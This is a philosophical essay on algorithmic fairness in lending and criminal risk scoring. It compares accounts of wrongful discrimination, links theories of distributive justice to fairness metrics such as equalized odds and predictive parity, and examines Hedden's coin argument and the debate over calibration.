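In *Faces of Inequality* (2020), the philosopher Sophia Moreau argues that discrimination wrongs people by failing to treat them as equals, and that it can do this in several ways, none of which requires ill will. It may subordinate a group by helping to keep its members below others in power and standing. It may deny people deliberative freedom, the freedom to decide how to live without having to treat their race, sex or a similar trait as a drawback. Or it may deny them a basic good, something they need to participate in society as equals.

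All three could apply to the lender. If the nurse has to consider leaving her relatives' neighborhood to get a mortgage, belonging to her community puts her at a disadvantage that other applicants don't face. Secure housing is plausibly a basic good, although she may be able to rent or borrow elsewhere. And if every lender uses a similar model, the minority as a whole may remain without property and the influence that comes with it.

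Critics can object that everyone has to treat some of their traits as drawbacks when making decisions. Careless drivers, for example, have to consider what insurers will charge them, and this is not unjust. Deciding which traits people should be free to ignore therefore seems to require a prior view of which treatment is unfair. Moreau does not claim an unlimited right to this freedom, and would weigh its importance to the person against the interests of others. This makes the account more plausible but less decisive, since two people could disagree about whether the nurse's freedom outweighs the lender's losses.

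Moreau has several grounds for objecting to discrimination, which helps with secret decisions. An applicant who never learns why a model refused her may not change her plans, so she may lose little deliberative freedom. Moreau can still object that the applicant lacks a basic good or that the refusals subordinate her group.

### Decisions that deepen existing inequality

Eidelson argued in a 2021 article that even accurate predictions can be troubling, because inequality does extra damage when it follows race or another visible identity, which Eidelson calls "patterned inequality". Employers who notice the pattern start using race to judge skill. People who expect this have less reason to acquire skills, so the stereotype becomes self-fulfilling. If the disadvantaged group also lives apart from others, each member's bad luck leaves relatives and neighbors less able to help one another.

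Even a lender with perfect foresight would maintain this pattern if it chose the safest borrowers. Real predictions make the pattern worse because people from a disadvantaged group who would succeed tend to share more traits with people who fail, so they look less promising than they are.

Eidelson's argument doesn't give the nurse a complaint of her own. Approving her loan matters because it would help to break the pattern, and it would matter just as much if the pattern had arisen innocently. But the argument depends on consequences. Eidelson imagines that a bank relaxes its mortgage criteria and many of the new borrowers default, leaving them worse off than if they had never borrowed. The original criteria might then be better for the minority, even though they produce a larger disparity.

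In *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice*, Hellman looks instead to past injustice. In Hellman's sense, someone compounds an injustice if they add to the harm it did to a person and take the injustice or its effects as a reason to do so. If having suffered child abuse predicts reoffending, a state that denies prisoners early release because they were abused compounds the injustice of the abuse. By contrast, an entrepreneur who opens a business near a competitor weakened by a robbery does not compound the robbery, unless the competitor's weakness was a reason for opening there.

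If past discrimination made the nurse's neighborhood risky, the lender compounds that injustice by counting its results against her. More accurate data would not prevent this. Hellman's *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* points out that past injustice can cause real differences in wealth, health and skills, and accurate data will record them.

Eidelson doubts that compounding injustice is a separate wrong. He attributes some of the idea's intuitive force to a general reason not to burden people who are already badly off, whether from injustice or bad luck, and some to the impression that anyone who makes use of an injustice accepts it. He imagines a wealthy recent immigrant from Africa who loses an opportunity because of a generalization about Black candidates. She has suffered little of the injustice behind the generalization, so the decision compounds almost nothing, but it seems just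 as troubling. Lippert-Rasmussen's *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World* also argues that the duty not to compound injustice gets some of its appeal from a different duty, and that algorithms rarely violate some versions of the duty not to compound injustice.

Hellman agrees that patterned inequality is harmful but denies that it explains all the unease about prediction. The nurse's case gives this view some support, because it is natural to think that the lender may have wronged the nurse, not just missed a chance to improve the city.

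Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021), in *Proceed with Caution*, argue that a lender like this fails even to treat like cases alike. They describe a single mother whose career has gaps because she could not find affordable child care. The model would treat her the same as an applicant who poses the same credit risk but has suffered no such disadvantage. They consider the two applicants relevantly different, because an unjust social structure helps explain the mother's risk but not the other applicant's.

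Deleting inputs does not solve this problem, because even a neighborhood's average temperature can be a proxy. Redlined areas are hotter today because they have more pavement and fewer trees. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach want decision-makers to gather more information about the effects of injustice, and to give applicants the benefit of the doubt when those effects are unclear. They use the term "doxastic negligence", or carelessness in forming beliefs, for deciding how to treat someone based only on an algorithm's output.

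Since injustice affects so many decisions, this much caution could stop lending altogether. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach reply that unjust decisions on a massive scale are worse than inefficient ones, and that a lender can suspend judgment about an applicant and still act. For example, it could approve more loans to disadvantaged groups or be ready to reverse its refusals. Their reply answers the objection that lending would stop, but it doesn't solve the problem in Eidelson's mortgage example, because the benefit of the doubt does not help a borrower who then loses the house.

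Kassam and Marino (2022), in *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination*, judge algorithms by their social impact. They consider the use of an algorithm racially discriminatory if it harms marginalized people in ways that add to racial stratification. Neither equal error rates nor perfect predictions would excuse a lender whose algorithm did this. They deliberately exclude similar disadvantages to the majority from their definition. Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, draws on feminist philosophy to argue that fairness metrics, which mostly come from theories of distribution, neglect social structures.

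Kassam and Marino discuss Hellman's objection that benefiting some members of a group cannot generally make up for treating other members unfairly. They answer that fairness may not be the central value in opposing racism. This answer is consistent, but it implies that refusing the nurse might not be discrimination if it somehow helped her community as a whole. She could reasonably ask why she had to be made worse off for the community to benefit.

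### Being judged by what other people did

The nurse might make a simpler complaint, that the lender judged her by her neighbors and not as an individual. But any prediction about her relies on data about people who resemble her in some way. Even her own payment history helps her only because earlier borrowers with similar histories tended to repay. More data can make the comparison group smaller and more relevant, but the model still compares her with other people. Mayson's *Bias In, Bias Out* argues that in a racially stratified world, the deep problem is prediction itself, because it uses the past to guess the future.

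A ban on generalizing would therefore rule out human loan officers as well as software. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes narrower proposals. One is to avoid generalizing from certain traits, such as race. Another, which it attributes to Eidelson, permits such generalizations if the decision-maker also pays attention to how a person's own choices set them apart from the group. Under this proposal, the lender must take the nurse's payment record seriously because it reflects what she did. The model does use her record, but gives it too little weight to offset her address. It is hard to say whether that is enough attention without knowing how much any applicant's conduct can affect the decision.

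Treating everyone the same can be fairer than treating people as individuals. Airports screen everyone's bags even though some passengers pose less risk, and many people would find it less fair to single out passengers who seem risky. A lender could similarly ignore zip codes and spread the extra cost of defaults across all its borrowers.

The encyclopedia also describes what the philosopher Grant calls "evidentiary unfairness". Disadvantaged people often lack the features that predict good outcomes, so those who are reliable have trouble showing it. This expresses the nurse's complaint better than a general objection to statistics, because she can accept that lenders must generalize and still object. It also explains why the mistakes fall so heavily on her group, where 360 good borrowers are refused per 1,000 applicants, compared with 160 in the rest of the city.

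### Who commits the wrong?

Thomsen holds that a hiring model can discriminate whether or not the employer meant it to. Of the accounts above, only the attitude-based one requires a mind that disrespects someone. Under the others, a decision can be wrong because of its effects, its social meaning or its procedure. Even so, blaming the software makes little sense, because it has no moral duties and cannot appreciate what it does to people. Reinhardt leaves open who owes the duty of respect when an algorithm makes the distinction, and whether people who merely witness a violation must respond.

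A sensible way to assign responsibility is to ask who could have acted differently. The model's developers chose its target and inputs, so they can look for a less harmful version. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach place duties on the people who use the score. Before refusing the nurse, a loan officer should consider whether the lender could offer different terms, how badly a refusal would affect her, and whether the officer's own biases are influencing the decision. If the lender requires the officer to follow the score, the officer can do none of this, and whoever set the policy is responsible. Narayanan (2026), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues more generally that harms can be assessed only in the organizational and political setting where a system operates.

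Kassam and Marino would focus less on blame and more on a collective responsibility to improve conditions. They answer the objection that companies exist to serve their shareholders by saying that managers must still act morally. Collective responsibility makes sense when a city is segregated and no single lender caused the segregation. But the nurse will have nobody to complain to unless somebody assigns the work of improving conditions.

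### Verdicts on the lender

The table applies each account to the case as described.

| What makes a disparity wrong | Verdict on the lender | Who answers for it | Fact that could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidable harm | Wrong if a less harmful model is available | Developers and lender | No alternative would leave applicants better off |
| Disrespectful attitude | No wrong shown | Managers, if anyone | They knew of a better model and did not care |
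| Demeaning treatment | Possibly wrong, because of the zip codes | Lender | The city had no history of redlining |
| Moreau's three grounds | Probably wrong | Lender | Applicants could easily borrow elsewhere on equal terms |
| Deepening group inequality | Wrong if refusals widen the gap | Lender and wider society | Extra loans would leave the minority poorer |
| Compounding injustice | Wrong | Lender | The neighborhoods became poor without any injustice |
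| Careless procedure | Wrong if the score alone decides | Loan officers and lender | Officers investigate the causes of a score and respond to them |
| Ignoring the individual | Uncertain | Developers and lender | No conduct, however good, could outweigh an address |

The accounts come closest to agreeing when a lender can reduce a disparity without giving anything up. Suppose the lender could drop zip codes and approve more minority borrowers who would repay, without any increase in defaults. Under nearly all the accounts, it would then have a reason to do so, and if the managers knew this and did nothing, their inaction would suggest disrespect as well.

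The views conflict if many of the additional borrowers would lose their homes. Concern about harm or group inequality could then favor the original model, but a demeaning rule would still be demeaning. Hellman's duty would apply to only some applicants. Refusing the nurse adds to the harm of past injustice because she would have repaid the loan and kept her house, but refusing a neighbor who would have defaulted may spare him a foreclosure. Both have a score of 12 percent, and the lender cannot tell them apart.

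## Which fairness criterion follows from which theory of justice?

A lender that wants to treat groups A and B fairly has to choose which rate to equalize, or decide that equal rates are the wrong goal. Theories of distributive justice, which concern how a society should share benefits and burdens, come closer to settling this than accounts of what makes discrimination wrong, which rarely do. Binns (2018), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, suggests that "fairness" in computer science is mostly a stand-in for egalitarian ideas that philosophers have long disputed.

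### What equal opportunity means

Formal equality of opportunity, also called "careers open to talents", requires a decision-maker to consider everyone who applies and judge them only by relevant qualifications. A lender satisfies it by leaving race and sex out of its model. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) describes an imaginary society where prejudice keeps many women out of higher education. An employer there who sets the same educational requirement for both sexes satisfies formal equality, although women are less likely to get a job. Libertarians require even less and would let a company use any information, including race, as long as it respects people's rights.

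The philosopher John Rawls thought formal equality inadequate. His principle of fair equality of opportunity requires that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it have the same prospects, whatever family they were born into. This means fair access to qualifications as well as fair competition between those who have them.

Luck egalitarians accept inequalities that result from people's choices but not those that result from brute luck. The economist John Roemer adds that circumstances can affect how much effort people make, so he compares each person's effort with that of others in the same circumstances. Heidari and colleagues contrast his view with Rawls's using four job applicants, with years of education as the measure of effort. Alice and Bob each have five years, Anna has three and Ben has seven. Rawls's view requires Alice and Bob to have equal prospects. Roemer's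 requires Alice and Ben to have equal prospects, because each has the most education among applicants of their sex. Bob might then get a worse job than Alice despite having the same education.

Luck egalitarianism also gives a reason to object to some of a model's inputs. Binns points out that COMPAS, the risk tool used in Florida, uses crime in a defendant's family, social circle and neighborhood as inputs. Few people choose these, so a luck egalitarian would object to using them even if they had no correlation with race.

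But choice is an imperfect test. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson objects that luck egalitarians would deny compensation to people who give up paid work to care for dependents, because they chose to do so. Binns imagines someone who stays in a high-crime neighborhood to help improve it. Staying is a choice, but it hardly seems a reason to give that person a worse score. A lender's data also seldom show why an applicant lives where they do.

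### From theories of opportunity to metrics

Heidari and colleagues connect these theories to fairness criteria by comparing what people get with what they deserve. Let d be the benefit that someone should receive, considering only things they are accountable for, and let a be the benefit they actually receive. The difference is the advantage that the model gives them:

u = a − d

Equal opportunity requires that people with the same d have the same chances of each value of u, whatever their group. Different assumptions about a and d produce different fairness criteria.

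| Criterion | What people deserve (d) | What people get (a) | Theory of opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The same for everyone | The decision | Rawls |
| Equalized odds | Their true outcome | The decision | Rawls |
| Equal accuracy | The same for everyone | An error, in either direction | Rawls |
| Predictive parity, for approvals and refusals | The model's prediction | Their true outcome | Luck egalitarian |

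In the row for equalized odds, a good borrower deserves a loan (d = 1) and a defaulter does not (d = 0). A good borrower has u = 0 with a loan and u = −1 without one, and a defaulter who gets a loan has u = 1. Good borrowers must therefore face the same risk of refusal in both groups, and defaulters must have the same chance of an undeserved loan.

Treating equalized odds as Rawlsian assumes that people are accountable for whether they would repay. If applicants in group B default more often because employers discriminate against them, this assumption is hard to defend, and Heidari and colleagues warn against using equalized odds without checking it. The label "Rawls" also overstates what the criterion covers, because a lender could satisfy equalized odds in a country where children from group B attend much worse schools, an inequality that would violate Rawls's principle.

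Predictive parity needs the odder assumption that people deserve whatever the model predicts. Heidari and colleagues defend this assumption with the example of drunk driving. The law punishes drunk drivers for the risk they take, whether or not they crash, because luck largely determines who does. The argument is stronger when a prediction reflects a person's own conduct than when it reflects their zip code.

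The link between predictive parity and luck egalitarianism is also weaker than the table suggests. Roemer compares people from different groups who hold the same rank within their own group. Heidari and colleagues treat approval as one rank and refusal as another in their proof. But the lender in the two-group example approves the top 80 percent of A and only the top 40 percent of B, so the middle applicant in A gets a loan and the middle applicant in B does not, even though Roemer would count their efforts as equal. Giving these two applicants the same prospects would bring the lender closer to demographic parity.

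Heidari and colleagues use their mapping to reinterpret the impossibility theorems. Equalized odds and predictive parity rest on incompatible assumptions about what people deserve. Usually at most one of these assumptions is acceptable, so there is often no moral reason to want both criteria. This helps a lender that has already decided what its applicants deserve, but not people who disagree about that, and Heidari and colleagues expect such disagreement to be common.

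### Which traits justify unequal prospects?

The philosophers Michele Loi and Anders Herlitz, with Heidari, proposed a more general principle called fair equality of chances. It requires that equally deserving people have the same expected benefit, whatever socially important group they belong to. They deliberately left "deserving" open, so it can refer to need, effort, contribution or anything else that justifies an unequal outcome. Specifying what counts as a benefit and what justifies having more of it yields a fairness criterion.

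Suppose a city gives families cash to keep children in school. If the money is the benefit, and the children who should get it are those who would otherwise drop out, then fairness requires equalized odds. These children must have the same chance of receiving the money in every group, and children who would stay in school anyway must also have the same chance across groups.

Loi, Herlitz and Heidari need a stranger example to justify predictive parity. A company lets amateurs drive racing cars and advises those at high risk of a fatal crash not to. They assume that survival is the only benefit that matters, that everyone the company clears to race deserves to survive, and that people who ignore its warning have no claim against it. A difference in recommendation then justifies a difference in the chance of survival, so drivers who receive the same recommendation must be equally likely to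 survive, whatever their group. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari concede that they chose this moral view to produce the result. Most real decisions fit neither pattern, and for those decisions the principle supports neither criterion.

Fair equality of chances concerns group averages, so it allows luck to favor some individuals within a group. The philosopher John Broome holds a stricter principle, that people with equal claims to a good should have equal chances of getting it. Sune Holm argues that criteria such as equalized odds apply Broome's principle. Castro and Loi, in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, reply that the principle concerns each individual's own chance. The loan example supports their reply. The lender approves 72 percent of the good borrowers in B, but none of them has a 72 percent chance of approval, because the 360 with high scores are certain to get a loan and the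 other 140 are certain to be refused.

### Principles beyond equal opportunity

In *Normative Principles for Evaluating Fairness in Machine Learning*, Leben (2020) applies five principles to an invented model for parole decisions about 600 white and 200 Black prisoners. In each group, the model labels half the prisoners high-risk and 90 percent of those reoffend, so it satisfies both demographic parity and predictive parity. But among prisoners who would not reoffend, it labels 17 percent of Black prisoners and 10 percent of white prisoners high-risk. It also labels 36 percent of Black reoffenders low-risk, compared with 7 percent of white reoffenders.

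An egalitarian has to decide which of these rates to equalize. Leben suggests that someone who holds designers responsible only for what they intend might look at the labels and approve of the model. Someone concerned with the people the model makes worse off would object, looking at the prisoners wrongly labeled high-risk. This second view also has a weakness, because it tolerates any inequality in who benefits from a mistake.

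A desert principle requires equal treatment of people who are alike in ways they can control. For example, it might require that Black and white prisoners with the same number of past convictions be treated equally, regardless of their parents' education. The usual objection is that even the capacity for hard work depends partly on upbringing and genes.

Leben's libertarian principle treats a group's base rate as its "investment" and forbids a model from enlarging existing inequality. In the example, 70 percent of Black prisoners and 48 percent of white prisoners reoffend, a gap of 22 percentage points. The gap in false positive rates is only 7 points, so it passes, but the gap in the rates of missed reoffenders is 29 points, so it fails. However, Leben's formula compares ratios instead of gaps, and by that test the false positive rates fail too, because they are 1.7 times as high for Black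 prisoners while the base rate is only 1.4 times as high. The libertarians whom Heidari and colleagues describe would impose no such limit, so a theory's name does not determine which metric follows from it.

A utilitarian assigns a value to every outcome, for the public and the prisoner, and maximizes the total. Leben supposes that releasing a dangerous prisoner does the public 400 units of harm, while detention does the prisoner and their family 100, or 200 if the prisoner would not have reoffended. Because Black prisoners' base rate is 1.4 times as high, Leben also gives 1.4 times the weight to wrongly detaining them and to correctly releasing them. Leben's table adds 400 when detention prevents a crime and subtracts 400 when a released prisoner commits one. This counts the same crime twice and biases the result toward detention.

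The fifth principle maximizes the benefit to whoever has least. Leben calls it prioritarian, but most philosophers call it maximin and reserve "priority" for a less extreme view.

### Choosing a metric step by step

Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, offer a procedure that makes these choices explicit:

1. State how much each combination of decision and outcome helps or harms the person concerned.
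2. Decide who has an equal claim to that benefit. This could be everyone, or only people with some trait such as need or merit.
3. Choose which groups to compare.
4. Choose the pattern that a just distribution should follow, such as equality.

The metric is then the average benefit in each group among people with equal claims. If the pattern is equality, the criterion is:

E(U | A, J = j) = E(U | B, J = j)

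E means the average, U is the benefit, and J = j picks out people who have the same claim.

Binns reports that egalitarians disagree about whether the benefit to equalize is welfare, resources such as income, or capabilities, meaning what people are able to do. Most fairness criteria leave this question out and count approval as equally good for everybody. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz argue in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* that fairness concerns how decisions affect people's lives, which cannot be determined from a prediction alone.

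In the lender example, suppose a loan is worth +1 to an applicant who repays it and −1 to one who defaults, and a refusal is worth 0. Suppose also that everyone in the two groups, A and B, has an equal claim. Baumann and colleagues recommend comparing only groups whose membership plausibly helps to cause the inequality, so comparing A and B is reasonable if they are ethnic groups with different histories.

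In A, 720 approved applicants repay and 80 default, so the average benefit is (720 − 80) / 1,000, or 0.64. In B, it is (360 − 40) / 1,000, or 0.32. The next table shows how changing the benefit or the claims affects the metric.

| Who has a claim | Benefit | Group A | Group B | Criterion if the pattern is equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | +1 for any approval | 0.80 | 0.40 | Demographic parity |
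| Those who would repay | +1 for approval | 0.90 | 0.72 | Equal opportunity |
| Those who would default | −1 for approval | −0.40 | −0.08 | Equal false positive rates |
| Those approved | +1 for repaying, −1 for defaulting | 0.80 | 0.80 | Predictive parity |
| Everyone | +1 for repaying, −1 for defaulting, 0 for refusal | 0.64 | 0.32 | None of the standard criteria |

Each familiar criterion therefore depends on moral assumptions. A bank that adopts equal opportunity for men and women assumes that a loan benefits both equally, that only people who would repay have a claim to one, and that what happens to defaulters doesn't matter. The last row of the table seems at least as reasonable, but it could not be derived from earlier guides. Baumann and colleagues point out that some of them, including *Group Fairness in Prediction-Based Decision Making* (2022), counted either the decision or the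 outcome as the benefit, but not a combination of the two.

### What each pattern says about the lender

The earlier profit calculations showed the lender's cheapest way of meeting each criterion. The fourth step applies the benefits in the last row above to those same decisions, which gives the following effects on applicants.

| Criterion | Average benefit in A | Average benefit in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
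| Predictive parity (the original decisions) | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Demographic parity | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Equalized odds | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.39 |

B does worst under equalized odds. To give B the same error rates as A, the lender approves 90 more people who repay and 160 more who default. B's average falls to (450 − 200) / 1,000, or 0.25. B was already the worse-off group, so the gap between the groups widens.

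Of these four options, strict equality favors demographic parity, which has the smallest gap. To close the gap completely, the lender would have to lower A's average to 0.32, because it cannot raise B's with the scores it has. An approval raises the average only if the applicant has more than a 50 percent chance of repaying, and the lender already approves everyone in B whose chance is that high.

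Under maximin, the lender should make the worse-off group's average as high as possible. Rawls defended a principle of this kind for society as a whole, accepting inequalities if they benefit the worst off. Maximin rules out equalized odds but ranks the other three options equally, because they all give B an average of 0.32.

The priority view counts everyone's benefit but gives extra weight to the worse off. Baumann and colleagues express it as a total to maximize:

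k × (average of the worse-off group) + (average of the better-off group), with k greater than 1

This selects the original decisions, because each alternative lowers one group's average without raising the other's.

Sufficientarianism requires every group to reach some minimum. If the minimum is 0.3, every option except equalized odds is acceptable. If it is 0.4, no option is, and the lender needs a better model.

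Maximin and priority can disagree when helping B means giving up a larger benefit to A. Suppose the lender can afford to improve its model for only one group. Better data on B would let it approve 450 good borrowers and 50 defaulters, raising B's average from 0.32 to 0.40. Better data on A would raise A's average from 0.64 to 0.74. Maximin and equality both favor spending the money on B. A utilitarian would spend it on A, where the gain is larger. The priority view favors B only if k is more than 1.25.

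These verdicts depend on the values from the first step. If a default harms an applicant only a little more than half as much as a repaid loan helps, equal error rates no longer hurt B. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) includes a lending example with values of +10 for a repaid loan, −5 for a default, −1 for refusing someone who would have repaid and 0 for refusing someone who would not. With these values, giving B the same error rates as A would raise B's average from 3.26 to 3.45 and narrow the gap. People who disagree about equalized odds may therefore be disagreeing about how badly a default hurts a borrower, which is partly an empirical question.

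Deciding who has a claim can matter just as much. In Baumann's example, stakeholders apply maximin and compare only the men and women who would repay. The best result under that rule is to lend to everyone who would repay, whatever happens to the others. If the lender in the two-group example approved everyone in B, the group's good borrowers would do as well as possible, but 500 people would default and the group's average benefit would fall to zero.

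Baumann tested this rule on German credit records, comparing more than 160,000 combinations of cut-offs for men and women. Most of the combinations with the best trade-offs between fairness and profit would have lost the bank money. A few did well on both, but the procedure offers no principled way to choose among them. It also compares only averages and cannot represent theories such as Robert Nozick's, in which justice depends on how people acquired what they own.

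### Leveling down

The row for demographic parity illustrates the leveling-down objection, which Thomsen raised against equalizing the accuracy of a tumor model. The lender nearly closes the gap by refusing 400 people in A, and nobody in B gains. This counts as an improvement under the standard criteria, because they all require equality.

Parity can even hurt both groups. Baumann and colleagues imagine a cancer drug with side effects that are more common in a minority. They value a year with untreated cancer at −0.4, a year on the drug without side effects at 0 and a year on the drug with side effects at −0.8. For a patient with a 40 percent chance of avoiding side effects, the expected value of taking the drug is 0.6 × −0.8, or −0.48, which is worse than leaving the cancer untreated. If a hospital already treats everyone whose chance of avoiding side effects is above 50 percent, it can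 equalize treatment rates only by treating minority patients whom the drug will probably harm, or by withholding it from majority patients whom it would probably help.

Heidari and colleagues found a similar problem when they predicted violent crime in 1,994 US communities. A method designed to limit differences in prediction errors between mostly white and other communities nearly eliminated them, but left the disadvantaged group much worse off than a method that maximized that group's average benefit. They invented the benefits for illustration, so the result shows only that reducing error differences and benefiting the disadvantaged group can require different methods.

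One reply is to replace equality with maximin, which Heidari and colleagues describe as true to the spirit of equal opportunity. Another is to keep equality as the goal but add a floor, so that no one can reach it by making the better-off group worse off. With the lender's current scores, no set of decisions could satisfy both equality and the floor.

An egalitarian can also defend equality itself in some settings. Binns draws on Michael Walzer's idea that different spheres of life have different standards of justice. For example, everyone should have an equal vote regardless of talent, while jobs may go to the best qualified. Airport security may resemble voting more than hiring, because searching one group more often can damage social solidarity even if the predictions are accurate. Searching some additional people from other groups would then help protect solidarity as well as spread the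 inconvenience. This defense is less convincing for loans, where refusing good borrowers in group A does little for the standing of group B.

The most practical reply is that the lender should collect better data instead of making anyone worse off. Baumann and colleagues agree that this may help, but doubt that it always will, because better data still reflect inequalities in society. Even with perfect forecasts, the average benefit would be 0.80 in A and 0.50 in B, because fewer applicants in B could repay. To close that gap without refusing good borrowers in A, someone would have to change the circumstances that make people in B less able to repay.

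## Can any statistical criterion settle whether a system is fair?

A statistical criterion isn't necessary for fairness if a plainly fair system can fail it. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, applied this test to eleven criteria and concluded that only calibration within groups might be necessary.

### Coins and rooms

Hedden imagines giving each person a coin at random. The coins are weighted differently, and each has a label with its true chance of landing heads. People then go into one of two rooms, also at random. An algorithm predicts whose coin will land heads. It uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5.

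This algorithm seems perfectly fair. It ignores which room a person is in, the labels are not proxies for the rooms, and no other method could be expected to predict better. Suppose room A contains 12 people with coins labeled 0.75 and 8 with coins labeled 0.125, while room B contains 10 with coins labeled 0.6 and 10 with coins labeled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels suggest, the results are as follows.

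| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins that land heads | 50% | 50% |
| People predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| Of those who get tails, share wrongly predicted heads | 30% | 40% |
| Of those who get heads, share wrongly predicted tails | 10% | 40% |
| Predictions of heads that are correct | 75% | 60% |
| Predictions of tails that are correct | 87.5% | 60% |
| All predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |

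The algorithm violates demographic parity, equalized odds, predictive parity and every other criterion on Hedden's list except calibration, which holds because the labels are accurate. The errors differ between the rooms because most coins in room A are easy to predict and all those in room B have close to even odds, not because of unequal base rates, which drive the impossibility theorems.

Base rate tracking is not on the list. The coin example could not count against it as a test of scores, because calibrated scores always satisfy it.

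Hedden's conclusion is only about whether an algorithm's predictions, not the decisions based on them, are unfair to people because of their group. But the argument doesn't depend on coins. Suppose a calibrated model predicts loan defaults from features that people acquired partly through injustice, and someone assigns those people to rooms at random. The error rates may differ between the rooms, but the model is not unfair to anyone because of their room.

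### Are social groups like rooms?

Unlike being in room B, race and sex affect people's education, housing, income and contact with the police, which then become inputs to a model. Hedden accepts this but replies that a single counterexample is enough to show that a criterion is not necessary for fairness. That is correct if the criterion is meant to apply to any groups. But someone could still hold that equal error rates are necessary for groups with a history of unjust treatment, and the coin example does not refute this narrower claim.

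The predictions also come from different sources, since a label describes one person's own coin, while a credit score comes mostly from the records of other people who resemble the applicant. In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarizes a reply to Hedden written with three colleagues. The reply argues that this difference matters morally and that different types of prediction need different fairness constraints. An applicant can object to the model's choice of people to group them with, an objection that nobody in Hedden's rooms has.

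Beigang (2023), in *Causal models and algorithmic fairness*, keeps equalized odds and predictive parity but uses a statistical technique called matching to choose which people are compared. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a steady job and refuses everyone else. In both groups, 90 percent of people with steady jobs would repay, and 50 percent of the others would. Group A has 800 people with steady jobs and 200 without, while group B has 400 and 600. The lender therefore refuses 12 percent of the people who would repay in A and 45 percent in B. If we compare only 400 people with steady jobs and 200 without from each group, the lender refuses 22 percent of those who would repay in both. Matching has made the base rates equal, so equalized odds and predictive parity can hold together.

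But matching also removed 400 people without steady jobs from group B. If they lack steady jobs because employers discriminate, the comparison hides part of the disadvantage, much as holding education constant hid the effect of Duke Power's diploma requirement. An evaluator must decide which differences between groups justify unequal treatment before choosing which characteristics to match on.

*Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility* (Honenberger, Ola and colleagues, 2024) tested matching on 8,732 records of defendants scored by COMPAS. The false positive rate was 22 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white ones. When the researchers paired defendants by sex, age, prior convictions and charge, the gap shrank to 8 points. The matched sample used some records up to seven times, and 51 percent of its defendants had no prior convictions,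 compared with 29 percent in the original data. It therefore represents the county's defendants poorly, but the remaining gap suggests that these four factors do not account for the entire difference.

### Does a calibrated score mean the same thing for everyone?

Hedden defends calibration by arguing that, without it, the same score would be different evidence about people from different groups. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, replies that calibration cannot guarantee that a score is the same evidence about everyone who receives it, because everyone belongs to many groups at once.

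Hu's example is Emily, a 20-year-old white woman with a risk score of 8 out of 10. Among people with that score, the predicted outcome occurs in 80 percent of white people, 80 percent of Black people and 80 percent of each age group, so the scores are calibrated by race and by age. But it occurs in 92.5 percent of the men who score 8, 67.5 percent of the women and 70 percent of the 20-year-old white women. Emily's chance could be 80, 70 or 67.5 percent, depending on the group used to estimate it. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and they have no generally accepted solution.

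Calibrating scores for more groups can improve predictions, but an imperfect model's scores will still be miscalibrated for some group, because someone could define a group made up of the people whose risk it misestimates. Hu adds that a decision-maker who could find the right group for each person could look up that group's risk directly and wouldn't need the scores to be calibrated.

A defender of calibration could make the weaker claim that a score means the same on average for each group. Hu thinks this offers little comfort to an individual, but it has practical value. In *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, Fleisher imagines a college admissions score for which a 7 means a 70 percent chance of graduating for men and a 60 percent chance for women. An admissions committee that knew this would have a reason to prefer men to women with the same score. Calibrating the score by sex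 would remove that reason, though it would not reveal any one applicant's chances.

It is less clear whether a lack of calibration is unfair in itself. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that people do not treat it as unfair bias in ordinary hiring, and finds it hard to see why algorithms should be different. Meeting the criterion also proves little about fairness because, as Fleisher notes, ordinary training often produces calibrated scores without special effort, even when the data reflect existing disparities.

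### What can unequal errors reveal?

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) argues that predictive parity concerns what a decision-maker should believe about someone with a given score, while fairness usually concerns what the decision-maker should do. That also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Hellman therefore compares the ratio of false positives to false negatives across groups, and uses the term "error ratio parity" for cases where the ratio is equal.

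In ProPublica's data, COMPAS made about 1.5 false positives for every false negative among Black defendants, compared with about 0.76 among white defendants. A court that detained everyone labeled higher-risk would accept about twice as many wrongful detentions per missed reoffender among Black defendants as among white defendants.

A difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives is a reason to suspect unfairness, but it doesn't prove it, because the ratio also depends on base rates. Suppose a tool has false positive and false negative rates of 20 percent in two groups of 1,000. If 500 people in the first group would reoffend, the tool makes 100 false positives and 100 false negatives. If 200 in the second group would reoffend, it makes 160 false positives and 40 false negatives. The ratios are 1 and 4, although the error rates are identical. Dividing the rates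 instead of the counts avoids this problem, but the ratios can still differ when the algorithm uses the same cut-off for both groups, as in Hedden's rooms, where they are 3 and 1. Hellman suggests that a difference may indicate biased data or an algorithm that compounds an earlier injustice, and an evaluator would then have to investigate whether either is present.

Babic and Johnson King (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness and resentment*, locate fairness in how much a decision-maker cares about people from different groups. A cut-off can reveal this. If p is the chance that a defendant will commit a crime, a court that wants to minimize expected harm should detain the defendant when:

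p × (harm of a missed crime) > (1 − p) × (harm of a wrongful detention)

If a court considers wrongful detention and wrongful release equally bad, it will detain defendants whose risk is above 50 percent. If it considers the wrongful detention of Black defendants only half as bad as their wrongful release, it will detain them at any risk above 33 percent, and they will suffer more false positives for each false negative. They could reasonably resent this lack of concern. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Babic and Johnson King treat unequal error ratios as prima facie evidence of unfairness, which other facts could outweigh.

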